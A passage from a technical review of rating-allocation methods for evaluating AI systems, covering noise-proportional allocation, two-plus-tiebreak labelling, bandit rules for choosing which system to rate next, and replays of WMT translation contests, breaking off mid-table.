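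Squared error and KL divergence therefore let an evaluator rank models by how well they capture a range of opinion without collecting many ratings per item, if the models' probabilities are available. But the scores include the raters' disagreement, so they don't show how close a model is to perfect.

### Models that answer differently each time

The studies also differ in the randomness of the models' answers. Dorner and Hardt give each classifier one fixed answer per item, while the simulated models answer K times. When the metric is accuracy, raising K therefore changes the models as well as the labels.

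Suppose that 80% of raters would call an item toxic, and model A does so 80% of the time. Model B copies A but replaces 30% of its answers with a coin toss, which makes it 71% likely to answer "toxic". If each answers once, A gives the majority's label nine percentage points more often than B. If each answers 25 times and the evaluator keeps the most common answer, the vote removes most of B's errors. A is then almost always right and B is right about 99% of the time, a gap of about one point. Pandita and colleagues similarly explain that accuracy did worse at high K in their simulations because more answers bring the worse model's score closer to the better model's.

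Part of the advantage of K = 1 for accuracy in these simulations is therefore unrelated to human labels. The majority vote may also be the wrong thing to test. If a chatbot will answer each user once, an evaluator needs to know how good one answer is, but a majority vote over 25 answers is a different and better system.

For metrics that compare distributions, the models' randomness adds to the error. An evaluator can usually sample a model many times for much less than the cost of a human rating, so the models and the raters don't need the same K. In the example with an even split, if the model's distribution is known exactly, its average total variation falls from 0.35 to 0.25 with ten raters. With one rater it stays at 1.0, because a single answer is always as far from an even split as possible. Using more model samples therefore reduces the number of human ratings needed, but total variation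 still requires several raters per item.

If a model's prediction is a single random answer, the variance of that answer adds to its squared error, so a faithful but variable model can lose to one that always gives the majority's answer. An evaluator who uses squared error with single human ratings should therefore obtain each model's probabilities directly or estimate them from many samples.

### What simulated ratings leave open

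A simulation can compare designs that would be too expensive to run with real raters, and the better model is known in advance. But its results depend on how it models raters' responses. Homan and colleagues chose the families of distributions by looking at histograms. None of their datasets had enough ratings per item to show the shape of opinion on a single item, so they assumed a bell curve. Their results for K = 100 depend on that assumption. If raters split into two opposing camps on an item, a mean and a spread describe their opinions badly, and the number of raters needed could be different.

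The simulations also compare artificial models, one perfect and the other the same model with added error, while real evaluations compare imperfect models that fail in different ways. Pandita and colleagues tried only one way of adding error and say that exploring others is important. The size of the error also matters. For hate speech about Brexit, Homan and colleagues found no design in their tables that detected the difference at ε = 0.05, but at ε = 0.2 a budget of 10,000 was enough. An evaluator cannot know in advance how far apart two models are, so these budgets are not general minimums.

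All three studies compare two models at a time and mostly test whether the difference is statistically significant. None measures how well a design ranks ten or twenty systems, as Kendall's tau would. They also draw their items at random from one population, so they can't show how a narrow or unrepresentative selection would harm the results. This risk is greatest for designs with fewer than ten items.

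Pandita and colleagues did not check their recommendations by collecting new ratings, because their laboratory could not afford the several sets with more annotations than needed that this would have required. Such a test would need real models and two independent groups of raters for each design, so that the two groups' rankings could be compared.

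## Extra ratings only for uncertain items

Every design so far has given each item the same number of ratings. But raters agree closely on some items and differ widely on others, so an evaluator could rate the easy ones once and use the leftover ratings on the rest.

### Ratings in proportion to noise

Suppose an evaluator has already chosen N items and wants as little rater error as possible in their average score. Item i has rater noise with standard deviation sᵢ and gets Kᵢ ratings. Raters then add this much variance to the average:

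(1/N²) × the sum of sᵢ²/Kᵢ over all items

One more rating on an item lowers its term by about sᵢ²/Kᵢ². If this gain is larger for one item than for another, moving a rating from the second to the first lowers the total, so the best allocation makes the gain equal for all items. That happens when sᵢ/Kᵢ is the same for every item, so each item's number of ratings should be proportional to the standard deviation of its noise. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*, and *Sigmoid-FTRL* (2025) credits the idea to Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934.

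Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, the noise standard deviation sᵢ is 0.1 for half of the items and 0.5 for the other half, and the budget allows an average of three ratings per item. The rule gives one rating to each low-noise item and five to each high-noise item. The average of sᵢ²/Kᵢ is then (0.01/1 + 0.25/5)/2 = 0.030, which is 31% lower than the (0.01/3 + 0.25/3)/2 = 0.043 from giving every item three ratings. Equal allocation would need 4.3 ratings per item to reach 0.030.

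However, the error from the choice of items stays exactly as it was. Suppose the interaction variance is a quarter of the average noise variance, as in the earlier examples, and each system gets 600 ratings. The following table compares several designs for ranking two systems on shared inputs, if an item is equally noisy for both systems:

| Design | Items | Standard deviation of the difference |
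|---|---|---|
| Three ratings on every item | 200 | 0.0275 |
| One on quiet items, five on noisy ones | 200 | 0.0250 |
| One on every item | 600 | 0.0233 |
| One on quiet items, two on noisy ones | 400 | 0.0224 |
| One on every item, with 168 quiet and 432 noisy items | 600 | 0.0213 |

Single ratings on 600 items beat the one-and-five design, even though that design uses perfect knowledge of the noise. Giving noisy items two ratings instead of five does slightly better than single ratings, so K = 1 is not always best when noise varies and the evaluator knows which items are noisy.

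But an evaluator with that knowledge can do better by using the extra ratings on additional noisy items, as the last row shows. By the variance formula, a new item reduces the variance more than a repeated rating when the items are equally noisy. The evaluator averages the two groups separately and weights them equally, so the result still describes an even mix. This is close to Neyman's original problem, which was how many people to sample from each group in a population. *TS-Neyman* (2026) applies it to pools of test examples, where sampling an example means paying for its label.

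### Finding out which items are noisy

Evaluators rarely know the noise in advance, so they have to estimate it from the ratings. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, analyse a two-stage design that starts with a pilot with equal numbers of ratings, then allocates the remaining ratings in proportion to the estimated standard deviations. For normally distributed ratings and one way of averaging them, they derive the exact condition under which the design beats equal allocation.

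For a few hundred items with noise of 0.1 and 0.5, the condition requires at least five pilot ratings on every item, but the evaluator in the example could collect only three. If the evaluator can tell the two groups apart beforehand, they can estimate the noise of each group instead. Five ratings per group then satisfy the condition, so a pilot for 200 items takes ten ratings instead of a thousand. Allocation by noise is therefore more practical for known categories, such as literary texts and speech transcripts, than for individual items.

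*On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that small pilots can also reduce precision in experiments that compare a treatment with a control. Allocating participants by the noise estimated in the pilot can be less precise than an even split if the two groups are about equally noisy or if the outcomes include rare extreme values. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) points out that the problem arises even with yes-or-no outcomes. If all the pilot answers in a group are the same, the estimated noise is zero and the rule assigns that group no more participants.

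If human raters are right 80% of the time on every item, two of them agree on 68% of items. A rule that treated agreement as zero noise would give all the remaining labels to the other 32%, although every item is equally noisy.

The size of the gain on real tasks is also unclear. In *How Many Workers to Ask?*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014) examined 250,000 answers to 2,700 multiple-choice tasks on Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform, with at least 50 answers per task. They measured each task's difficulty by the gap between the shares of its two most popular answers, and found that the gaps were spread almost evenly over a wide range.

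Concentrating ratings on uncertain items makes an average more precise, but by less than it might seem, because rater noise varies much less than difficulty does. If tasks had two possible answers and the gap between their shares of the ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 1, an evaluator who knew every item's noise and allocated ratings accordingly would reduce the rater variance of an average by only about 7% compared with equal allocation. A 50–50 item has a standard deviation of 0.5, and an 80–20 item still has one of 0.4. Only nearly unanimous items are much less noisy.

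### Two labels, and a third if they differ

A simpler rule, which requires no estimate of noise, is to have two raters label each item and add a third only if they disagree. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a version of this rule in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, an audit of how language-processing papers report human annotation. Two people coded each task and discussed their disagreements, and a third person settled any that remained.

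If the raters work independently, this rule always gives the same label as a majority of three, because a third rater cannot outvote two who agree. It costs less, though. Two raters who are each right with probability q disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so the average number of labels per item is

2 + 2q(1 − q)

At q = 0.8 this is 2.32, a saving of 23% over always collecting three.

For choosing the better of two classifiers, Dorner and Hardt's theorem favours single labels over majority votes of a fixed size, but it doesn't cover this rule, which they thought might be competitive. The Hoeffding comparison from their paper extends to it easily. Write d for the probability of disagreement, 2q(1 − q). The vote multiplies the measured gap between the classifiers by 1 + d, and each item costs 2 + d labels. Single labels have the better guarantee whenever

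(1 + d)² < 2 + d

which simplifies to d + d² < 1. Since d is at most 0.5, the left side is at most 0.75, so single labels on more items come out ahead at every q. At q = 0.8, voting widens the gap by a factor of 1.32 and would have to widen it by 1.52. When raters are barely better than chance, the two numbers are 1.50 and 1.58, which is close. If label accuracy varies between items, voting gains no more than this, so the conclusion is the same.

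This compares guaranteed limits on how often each method fails, so it doesn't prove that single labels fail less often. But the worked case, with classifiers at 80% and 81% accuracy and 1,500 labels, agrees with it. By the normal approximation, single labels pick the better classifier 66% of the time, the tie-break rule 64%, and three labels on every item 62%.

The cost of new items can reverse the order. By the same comparison, the tie-break rule has the better guarantee at q = 0.8 once preparing an item costs more than about 0.8 times as much as a label. Collecting three labels on every item is never the better choice, because the tie-break rule gives identical labels for less money.

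*Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* tested the tie-break rule on a slightly different task, in which people choose the better of two generated sentences. The evaluator collects judgements until Hoeffding's inequality shows, at a chosen confidence level, that one model is better. In simulations with 99.9% confidence, single judgements needed 338 labels on average, the tie-break rule 461 and a majority of five 722. When the models were closer in quality, single judgements needed 4,491 labels and the tie-break rule 6,729.

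The methods ranked in the same order in the paper's experiment with real people. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared 500 pairs of sentences for naturalness, with ten workers per pair, and the researchers resampled the workers' answers. Comparing two models of similar quality took 281 labels with single judgements and 430 with the tie-break rule.

Raters agreed less in another round of the same comparison, on a different day. In that round, 20% of the resampled evaluations with single judgements used all 500 pairs without reaching a decision, while those with the tie-break rule always reached one. An evaluator who cannot get more items may therefore need the repeated labels.

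### Bias from stopping when raters agree

The tie-break rule is the simplest of the rules that stop collecting labels once raters agree enough. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) uses a statistical test that continues until the evidence for one answer is strong enough or the item reaches a limit, such as ten labels. Abraham and colleagues' rules also account for each worker's past reliability. They found that good and bad workers differ mainly on hard tasks, so their method gives better workers more weight the longer a task remains undecided.

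Rules that collect extra ratings only for uncertain items work well for finding the right label for each item. They cause problems when an evaluator averages the ratings to score a system, because the number of ratings collected depends on the ratings themselves.

Suppose that 80% of raters give each of a system's translations 90 points, and the other 20% notice a serious error and give 40. The true average is 80. The evaluator collects two ratings, adds a third if they differ, and averages whatever is there. In 64% of cases both ratings are 90 and the item scores 90. In 4% both are 40. In the remaining 32%, the three ratings average 70. The expected score is therefore

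0.64 × 90 + 0.04 × 40 + 0.32 × 70 = 81.6

A rival system whose translations every rater scores at 80 still averages 80. The two systems are equally good, but the rule puts the first ahead by 1.6 points, more than five times the gap between Erlendur and GPT-4.1 in the Icelandic contest. Rating more items does not remove this bias and only makes the wrong result more certain. An evaluator can avoid the bias by averaging only the first two ratings of each item, which are collected regardless of the scores, but then the third rating does not affect the ranking.

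Two raters can also agree on the wrong label. With q = 0.8, this happens for 4% of items, and the tie-break rule never adds ratings to them. It happens more often when raters share a misunderstanding.

### Relabelling training data

Much of the older research on selective relabelling concerned training data. Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) extended a 2008 paper by Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*. They took eight standard datasets, simulated raters who were right 60% of the time, and trained decision trees on the resulting labels.

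Their first selection rule relabeled the items whose labels were most mixed. It worked at first, but then did worse than giving every item the same number of labels. It kept selecting a small set of contested items and never revisited items whose labels agreed on the wrong answer. With three labels per item, each 60% likely to be correct, 28% of items have unanimous labels, and nearly a quarter of those are wrong. By contrast, an item with 600 positive and 400 negative labels looks contested, although its majority label is almost certainly right.

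Ipeirotis and colleagues therefore estimated the probability that each item's majority label was wrong, which depends on how many labels it has as well as on how they split. They also trained a classifier on the noisy labels and used its uncertainty to flag suspicious items. They measured the resulting models by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1:

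| How the next item to relabel was chosen | Average AUC over eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Every item in turn | 0.770 |
| Highest probability of a wrong majority label | 0.789 |
| That probability combined with the classifier's uncertainty | 0.823 |

The simulated raters were equally accurate on every item, so the gain came from repairing wrong labels, not from finding noisier items.

Later results on training data vary. In *ActiveLab* (2023), relabelling appeared vital when more than 20% of labels were wrong, in an experiment with a pool of only 1,500 unlabelled examples. In *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026), even relabelling randomly chosen examples improved a model compared with no relabelling. According to Dorner and Hardt, a 2021 study by Chen and others found that single labels on more data were better for fine-tuning language models when the label errors were realistic, and Lin, Mausam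 and Weld showed in 2014 that the benefit of relabelling depends on the task and the learning algorithm's settings.

None of this settles how to label a test set. A flexible model can learn wrong labels from its training data and repeat them, but wrong labels in a test set don't change how the systems rank as long as the labeling mistakes are unrelated to the systems' errors.

### Repeated queries to automatic judges

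The most direct recent test of giving noisier items more ratings used language models as raters. A language model can score the same answer differently each time, so evaluators often average several scores. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) collected 30 scores for each of 1,000 chatbot answers from two small models, on four qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then simulated different ways of dividing a limited number of scores among the answers by drawing from the stored scores.

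Saha and colleagues' method first queries the judge about 20 times on every answer, then repeatedly queries the answer with the largest ratio of estimated variance to number of queries. They wanted to minimise the largest error among the 1,000 scores, which requires allocating queries in proportion to variance rather than standard deviation. In the earlier example, a noisy item would get 25 times as many ratings as a quiet one instead of five times.

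With 50,000 queries, the largest error was 16% to 36% lower than under equal allocation. Saha and colleagues conclude that their method needs about half as many queries for the same accuracy. Their figures only partly support this, because the method with 50,000 queries did at least as well as equal allocation with 100,000 in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality.

The method also depended heavily on the initial estimates. When Saha and colleagues shortened the first phase to about 11 queries per answer, the error stopped falling early, and by 50,000 queries the advantage over equal allocation had almost disappeared. Twenty queries per answer are affordable with an automatic judge, at a cent or less each by their estimate, but few evaluators could pay for 20 human ratings per item just to decide how to allocate the rest.

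## Rules for choosing which system to rate next

An evaluator can also divide ratings unevenly between systems. The Icelandic contest gave its weakest entry as many ratings as its winner, although far fewer would have been enough to rank it. The number of ratings needed to order two systems is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between them. If each rating still has a standard deviation of 15 points after input difficulty cancels out, ordering two systems correctly with a probability of about 98% takes 200 shared inputs when they are 3 points apart and about two when they are 30 points apart. An evaluator who mainly wants to know the winner could drop weak systems early and use their ratings on the contenders, but would first need some ratings to find out which systems are weak.

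### The allocation problem

Zouhar and colleagues treat choosing which system to rate next as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and uses the results so far to choose which arm to pull next. Here each system is an arm, and rating one more of its outputs is a pull. The gambler wants to win money along the way, but the evaluator only needs to identify the best system at the end. Researchers call this version of the problem *best-arm identification*.

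Every system works through the same list of inputs, with one rating per output, so the evaluator only has to decide which system to rate next. Zouhar and colleagues put the list in random order and begin with a *warm-up*, in which raters judge every system on the first few inputs (five in their experiments) to give each one a provisional average. Then a rule picks the next system based on the ratings so far, until the budget runs out.

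### Weighting the top of the ranking

To compare rules, one has to decide how much each mistake in the ranking matters. Zouhar and colleagues use the weighted Kendall's tau introduced earlier. If ω is a system's weight, the formula is:

weighted τ = (sum of ωᵢ × ωⱼ × sᵢⱼ over all pairs) / (sum of ωᵢ × ωⱼ over all pairs)

Here sᵢⱼ is 1 if the two rankings put systems i and j in the same order and −1 if they don't. If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary tau. The usual weight is one over the square of the rank, so four systems have weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The pair ranked first and second then gets 53% of the total weight, and the pair ranked third and fourth gets 1.5%.

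These weights are steep. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014), which introduced this kind of weighted tau, favors weights of 1/rank. It found that logarithmic weights gave nearly the same values as the ordinary tau, while quadratic weights gave values too unrelated to it. An evaluator who cares about the top three could instead give those systems a weight of 1 and divide a total weight of 1 among the others. The choice of weights depends on the purpose of the evaluation, but evaluators should make it before choosing a rule, because the weights determine how many ratings each system deserves.

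### Five rules

*Sampling by inverse rank* draws the next system at random, with probability inversely proportional to its current rank. The top-ranked system is twice as likely to be drawn as the second and four times as likely as the fourth.

*Mostly-the-leader sampling*, known as ε-greedy in the bandit literature, gives the current leader a weight of 1 − ε and every other system a weight of ε divided by the number of systems. Zouhar and colleagues set ε to 0.5.

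*Boltzmann sampling* chooses each system with probability proportional to e^(average score / *temperature*), where the temperature is a constant. Systems with similar averages have similar chances of being chosen, whatever their ranks.

The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule involves no random draw. It adds a bonus to each system's average and picks the system with the highest total:

average + γ × √( ln(all ratings so far) / ratings of this system )

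The bonus is large for a system with few ratings and shrinks as ratings accumulate. A system can therefore be chosen next because it scores well or because little is known about it. The constant γ, which is √2 in the experiments, sets the balance between these two reasons.

*Successive rejects* gives every remaining system the same number of ratings in each phase, then drops the one with the lowest average. Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck published the usual schedule in 2010. With four systems and 400 ratings in total, the first system drops out when each system has 63 ratings, the second when each remaining system has 84, and the third when the last two have 126 each.

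The following table shows how each rule would divide 400 ratings among the top four Icelandic entries if their averages stayed at 87.5, 77.6, 68.3 and 68.0 throughout. It ignores the warm-up and puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with a temperature of 1:

| Rule | Human translators | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Erlendur | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Inverse rank | 192 | 96 | 64 | 48 |
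| Mostly the leader | 229 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Boltzmann | 113 | 102 | 93 | 93 |
| Upper confidence bound | 185 | 96 | 60 | 59 |
| Successive rejects | 126 | 126 | 84 | 63 |

Mostly-the-leader sampling is as likely to pick the last system as the runner-up, so it is a poor way to check whether the leader is really the best. Boltzmann sampling is nearly uniform here only because of the score scale. If the scores ran from 0 to 100 with the same temperature, it would be about 20,000 times as likely to pick the human translators as Gemini. The UCB rule also depends on the scale, because its bonus doesn't grow with it. Inverse rank uses only the order of the systems, so it works the same way on any scale.

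Successive rejects needs to know the budget in advance to plan its phases, whereas the sampling rules can continue if the budget increases. Successive rejects also never revisits a system that it has dropped, so it cannot correct an early mistake. Zouhar and colleagues prove that any rule converges on the true ranking as the budget grows if each system's chance of selection stays above some fixed minimum. All three sampling rules meet this condition. Zouhar and colleagues describe UCB as an exception, but their proof just doesn't cover it. UCB should converge too, because its bonus for a neglected system keeps growing until the system is selected again.

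A bad warm-up can distort a small evaluation even if the rankings would converge in the long run. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, an average of five has a standard error of 11 points, more than the gap between the human translators and Gemini. *Pearmut* (2026), which describes an annotation tool with inverse-rank sampling, gives an example with three models, A, B and C, in descending order of quality. After five items, the tool concentrates on A and C, and only later on A and B. It corrects the mistake because C keeps getting ratings, which lower its average to its true level. A good system that starts badly recovers more slowly because its low rank brings it fewer ratings. The final averages of such systems therefore tend to be too low, and *Pearmut* warns that sampling better systems more often introduces selection bias.

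### Why the square root

The inverse-rank rule has a mathematical justification. If system m has nₘ ratings and each rating has variance σ², the variance of its average is σ²/nₘ. Zouhar and colleagues look for the allocation that minimises

the sum of ωₘ × σ²/nₘ over all systems

for a fixed total number of ratings. As in Neyman allocation, the best split makes the gain from one more rating, here about ωₘ × σ²/nₘ², the same for every system. The gains are equal when nₘ is proportional to √ωₘ.

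If each system's variance is weighted by 1/rank², the weighted sum is smallest when ratings are allocated in proportion to the square roots of the weights. These are 1/rank, so the best allocation is the inverse-rank rule. With four systems and 400 ratings, it gives them 192, 96, 64 and 48 ratings. The weighted sum of variances is then 24% lower than with 100 ratings each, and equal allocation would need about 525 ratings to match it. With weights of 1/rank, the split would be about 144, 102, 83 and 72. If every system matters equally, equal numbers of ratings are best. The evaluator doesn't know the true ranks, so the rule uses the current ones and approaches these shares only as the ranking settles.

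However, the sum that the proof minimises is a proxy for ranking error. The chance of putting two systems in the wrong order depends on both the gap between them and the variance of their averages, but the sum doesn't include the gap. The formula therefore gives the leader 192 ratings whether it is 20 points ahead or 0.2.

The proof also assumes that every system's ratings are equally noisy. In Zouhar and colleagues' translation data, better systems had slightly less variable scores. If noise differs between systems, then by the same argument nₘ should be proportional to √ωₘ times the system's standard deviation. If the leader's standard deviation were 20% below the others', the best split would be about 170, 106, 71 and 53.

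A third assumption matters more when systems share inputs. The proof treats their averages as independent, but two systems that translate the same paragraph share its difficulty. Let V be the variance of everything except difficulty, and D the variance of difficulty, as before. If one system has ratings on the first n inputs and another on only the first m of them, the difference between their averages has the variance

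V × (1/n + 1/m) + D × (1/m − 1/n)

Difficulty cancels only on the inputs that both systems share, so an uneven allocation brings some of it back. If V and D are both 5, the variance of the difference between the top two systems is 0.100 with 100 ratings each, and 0.104 with 192 for the leader and 96 for the runner-up. Here the leader's extra ratings don't help to separate the two systems, and the runner-up has four fewer ratings than under equal allocation.

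Inverse-rank sampling does much better with many systems. If fifteen systems share 1,500 ratings, it gives the top two 452 and 226 instead of 100 each, and the variance of their difference falls to 0.044. The extra ratings come from lower-ranked systems, and the last one gets only 30. The test set must have at least 452 inputs, because each of the leader's ratings needs a different one.

### Confusion minimisation

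Zouhar and colleagues also propose a rule that takes the gaps into account. For each pair of systems, it estimates the probability that their current order is correct:

P(a, b) = Φ( |averageₐ − average_b| / √(σₐ²/nₐ + σ_b²/n_b) )

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable stays below the value in brackets, and σₐ and σ_b are the standard deviations of the two systems' ratings so far. The rule then works out what this probability would be if system a had one more rating and its average stayed the same. Only nₐ changes, to nₐ + 1, and the result is P⁺(a, b). The next rating goes to the system with the largest value of

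ωₐ × the sum of ω_b × (P⁺(a, b) − P(a, b)) over all other systems b

In words, this is the gain in certainty about the system's place relative to every rival, with more weight on places near the top. (The pseudocode in their paper prints the subtraction the wrong way round.)

Suppose each of the four Icelandic entries has 30 ratings with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the weights are 1/rank². The estimated probability that the human translators really beat Gemini is 93.7%, and one more rating for either would raise it to 93.9%. The totals for the four systems, in millionths, are:

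| System | Weight | Weighted gain from one more rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human translators | 1 | 400 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1/4 | 452 |
| Erlendur | 1/9 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1/16 | 32 |

Gemini gets the next rating even though the leader has four times its weight, because Gemini has rivals on both sides that are close enough for a rating to matter, while the leader has only one such rival.

Erlendur and GPT-4.1 are 0.3 points apart, and the rule does little to separate them, only partly because their weights are low. Under the formula, which holds the averages fixed, extra ratings hardly raise the certainty about a near-tie. The gain for a pair is largest when the gap is about one standard error and falls to zero when the averages are equal. If the top two systems were exactly tied, the rule would therefore assign no ratings to separate them until another comparison led it to rate one of them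 and the new ratings changed that system's average. This can delay the comparison that matters most to the evaluator.

The formula also ignores shared inputs, so it overestimates the uncertainty about systems with many inputs in common. Its advantages are that it uses the gaps and can handle a new system added partway through. The new system has few ratings and an uncertain average, so one more rating is likely to help a lot, and the rule picks that system often until it has caught up.

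### When easy inputs come first

All these rules compare averages over different numbers of inputs. This is fair if the inputs are in random order, but an evaluator may want to start with difficult inputs, which often separate systems better, or with those that give the most information per minute of rating. Each system's average then depends on how far down the list it has got.

Suppose the inputs run from easy to hard. System A is better than system B by 10 points on every input, and A has ratings on four inputs while B has ratings on two:

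| Input | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 95 | 85 |
| 2 | 85 | 75 |
| 3 | 65 | none (model fills in 55) |
| 4 (hardest) | 55 | none (model fills in 45) |
| Average of actual ratings | 75 | 80 |
| Average with filled-in scores | 75 | 65 |

B appears to be 5 points better only because raters haven't scored it on the hard inputs. Adding more inputs in the same order would not remove this bias as long as the systems had different numbers of ratings.

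To correct it, Zouhar and colleagues fit their *additive model* of quality, difficulty and noise to the ratings, choosing the qualities and difficulties that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. In the table, inputs 1 and 2 show that A is 10 points better than B. A's scores on inputs 3 and 4 show how difficult those inputs are, so the model predicts 55 and 45 for B, which puts the averages in the right order.

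Adaptive rules give weak systems the fewest ratings, so rating easy inputs first inflates their scores and can rank them above better systems. Rating hard inputs first makes weak systems look worse than they are, which mostly widens existing gaps. But it also makes it harder for a good system to recover from a bad start, because its low rank keeps it on the hard inputs.

The filled-in scores rely on the assumption that systems and inputs don't interact. If B handled difficult inputs unusually well, the model would still predict that it trails A by 10 points there, and more ratings for A would not reveal the error. Raters may also become stricter as weak systems drop out and the outputs they see improve, which would make late ratings incomparable with early ones. Zouhar and colleagues leave this problem to the design of more objective rating instructions.

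### Choosing which pairs to compare

In some evaluations, raters see two systems' outputs for the same input and say which is better. Researchers call the problem of choosing which pair of systems to compare at each step a *duelling bandit*. With 28 systems there are 378 pairs, so comparing every pair equally often is expensive.

In *Active Evaluation*, Mohankumar and Khapra (2022) tested 13 duelling-bandit algorithms on human judgements from 13 datasets, which covered translation, summarisation, paraphrasing, grammar correction and turning data into text. Each dataset had 7 to 28 systems, one of which beat every other in direct comparison. They ran each algorithm 200 times on every dataset and recorded how many comparisons it took before at least 190 runs named that system the winner.

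The best algorithm, Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence (RMED), estimates how likely each system is to be the overall winner. It draws a system according to these estimates and pairs it with the rival most likely to beat it. Strong candidates therefore keep meeting their most dangerous opponents, and weak systems soon stop appearing. On average, RMED needed 80% fewer comparisons than sampling all pairs equally, but the saving varied:

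| Dataset | Systems | All pairs equally | RMED | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish–English translation, 2015 | 14 | 2,837 | 1,707 | 40% |
| German–English translation, 2016 | 10 | 3,032 | 864 | 72% |
| Summaries of online posts | 11 | 5,893 | 1,162 | 80% |
| Data to text | 16 | 65,739 | 3,753 | 94% |
| Paraphrases | 28 | 825,211 | 24,132 | 97% |

The savings are largest with many systems because the baseline's annotation count grows with the number of pairs, while RMED's grows roughly with the number of systems. But collecting scores instead of comparisons also takes annotations in proportion to the number of systems, so the 80% should not be read as a saving over an ordinary contest like WMT's.

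The count of comparisons also overstates how much time raters save. In the translation data, raters ranked five outputs at once, and the researchers converted each ranking into ten comparisons. An algorithm that selects one pair at a time gets only one comparison from each task. Some baseline figures also exceed the number of comparisons in the datasets. The paraphrase data contained 151,148 comparisons, so the simulation must have reused many of them. These figures are more useful for comparing algorithms on a fixed set of judgements than for estimating how many new ones an evaluator would need.

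Mohankumar and Khapra then used automatic metrics to replace some of the human judgements. Their best method first removes any system that the metric rates as poor even after a generous allowance for its uncertainty. People then judge only the pairs of outputs for which the metric's prediction is uncertain. With a metric trained on earlier human comparisons, this cut the remaining human judgements by 90% on average. But a bad metric can increase the number of judgements needed. With a different metric on one grammar-correction dataset, the method needed 9,995 judgements, compared with 9,364 for RMED alone. On the summaries, every metric's agreement with people was below chance, so the researchers left that dataset out. They advise evaluators to label a few examples first and drop the metric if its accuracy is near chance.

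All these savings apply to finding the single best system. Mohankumar and Khapra leave finding the best few systems to future work, and an algorithm that avoids comparing weak systems collects little evidence about their order.

In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) studied full rankings as well as the top three, using game-playing programs and simulated scores instead of human judgements. In each round, an algorithm picks a task and two agents, receives both scores and updates its ranking. They adapted a duelling-bandit method, KemenyEl, but their version picks its pairs at random, and they report no reduction in the number of judgements from it.

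Lanctot and colleagues found that ranking by average score and UCB were among the best methods when the simulated tasks mostly agreed on the order of the agents. On real scores from 57 Atari games, these two were the worst of the sixteen methods at identifying and ordering the top three agents. In 15 of the games, the agents' order differed strongly from the overall ranking. The study defined the correct ranking for Atari as the one closest to the games' separate rankings, so a method based on averages was estimating a different ranking. Allocating ratings by average score is therefore a poor choice for an evaluator who wants the system that wins on most inputs.

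### Ratings first, comparisons later

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating shows roughly how good a system is, but it can't separate two good systems that both get a thumbs-up almost every time. Comparing them directly can, but early on a comparison may be wasted on two weak systems. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) combines ratings and comparisons to choose the best k candidates, which could be AI models or job applicants.

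The method assumes that each candidate has a hidden quality, which it estimates with a margin of uncertainty. After each judgement, it sets a cut-off so that, on average, k candidates lie above it. It then calculates how far each candidate's true quality is expected to lie on the wrong side of the cut-off. This expected error is large for candidates near the cut-off and for those with very uncertain estimates. Finally, it chooses the rating or comparison that should reduce the total expected error most per unit of cost.

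Near the end of the budget, the method switches to a short-sighted rule that assigns value to a judgement only if it could change the selection immediately. This rule can get stuck if used from the start, because one yes-or-no answer moves the estimates only a little. Often no single judgement could change the selection, so the rule assigns every judgement a value of zero.

Goldberger and Rudi tested the method in simulations with 10 to 160 candidates and a budget equal to four ratings per candidate. The simulated raters' ratings were right 75% of the time and their comparisons 85%, and each comparison used as much of the budget as two or three ratings. In the first half of the budget, the method mostly collected ratings, spread almost evenly across candidates. It then gradually shifted to comparing candidates near the cut-off.

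The loss in quality from choosing the wrong candidates was 1.3 to 16 times as high with ratings alone as with a mixture of ratings and comparisons. The value of mixing depends on the price of comparisons. When they cost only twice as much as ratings, using comparisons alone did about as well as mixing the two. When they cost three times as much, the loss rose by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mixture. A simpler plan that spent half of the budget on ratings and the rest on comparisons came close to the full method in some cases, but the full method did better in 22 of the 24 settings, by up to 29%.

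These gains depend on knowing how accurate the raters are. When the simulated raters were right 85% of the time on ratings and 90% on comparisons, but the method assumed 75% and 85%, its loss was 41% higher with 80 candidates and 74% higher with 160 than with the correct figures. It assigned too much confidence to candidates with several early thumbs-ups and began comparing them before collecting enough ratings of the others.

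The model also doesn't account for inputs. Each judgement is about a candidate as a whole, which suits job applicants better than translation systems. If raters judged each system on a different paragraph, the method would treat a thumbs-up due to an easy paragraph as evidence that the system was good. With only about four ratings per system, such luck would be unlikely to average out, so an evaluator of AI systems would have to use the same inputs for every system or add input difficulty to the model.

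## Adaptive rules tested on completed and live evaluations

Researchers usually test an adaptive rule by *replay*. They take a finished evaluation in which people rated every system on every input, hide the ratings, and reveal each one only when the rule selects it. They then compare the rule's ranking with the *reference ranking*, which uses all the stored ratings. A replay needs no new ratings, so researchers can repeat it hundreds of times.

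### Thirty-seven translation contests

Zouhar and colleagues replayed 37 contests from the 2023 to 2025 editions of WMT, each covering one language pair in one year. The contests had 15 systems and 570 inputs on average, and 290,000 ratings in total. The researchers ran each rule with 100 random seeds at a range of budgets and averaged the results:

| Rule | Weighted τ | Plain τ | Agreement between repeats |
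|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.904 |
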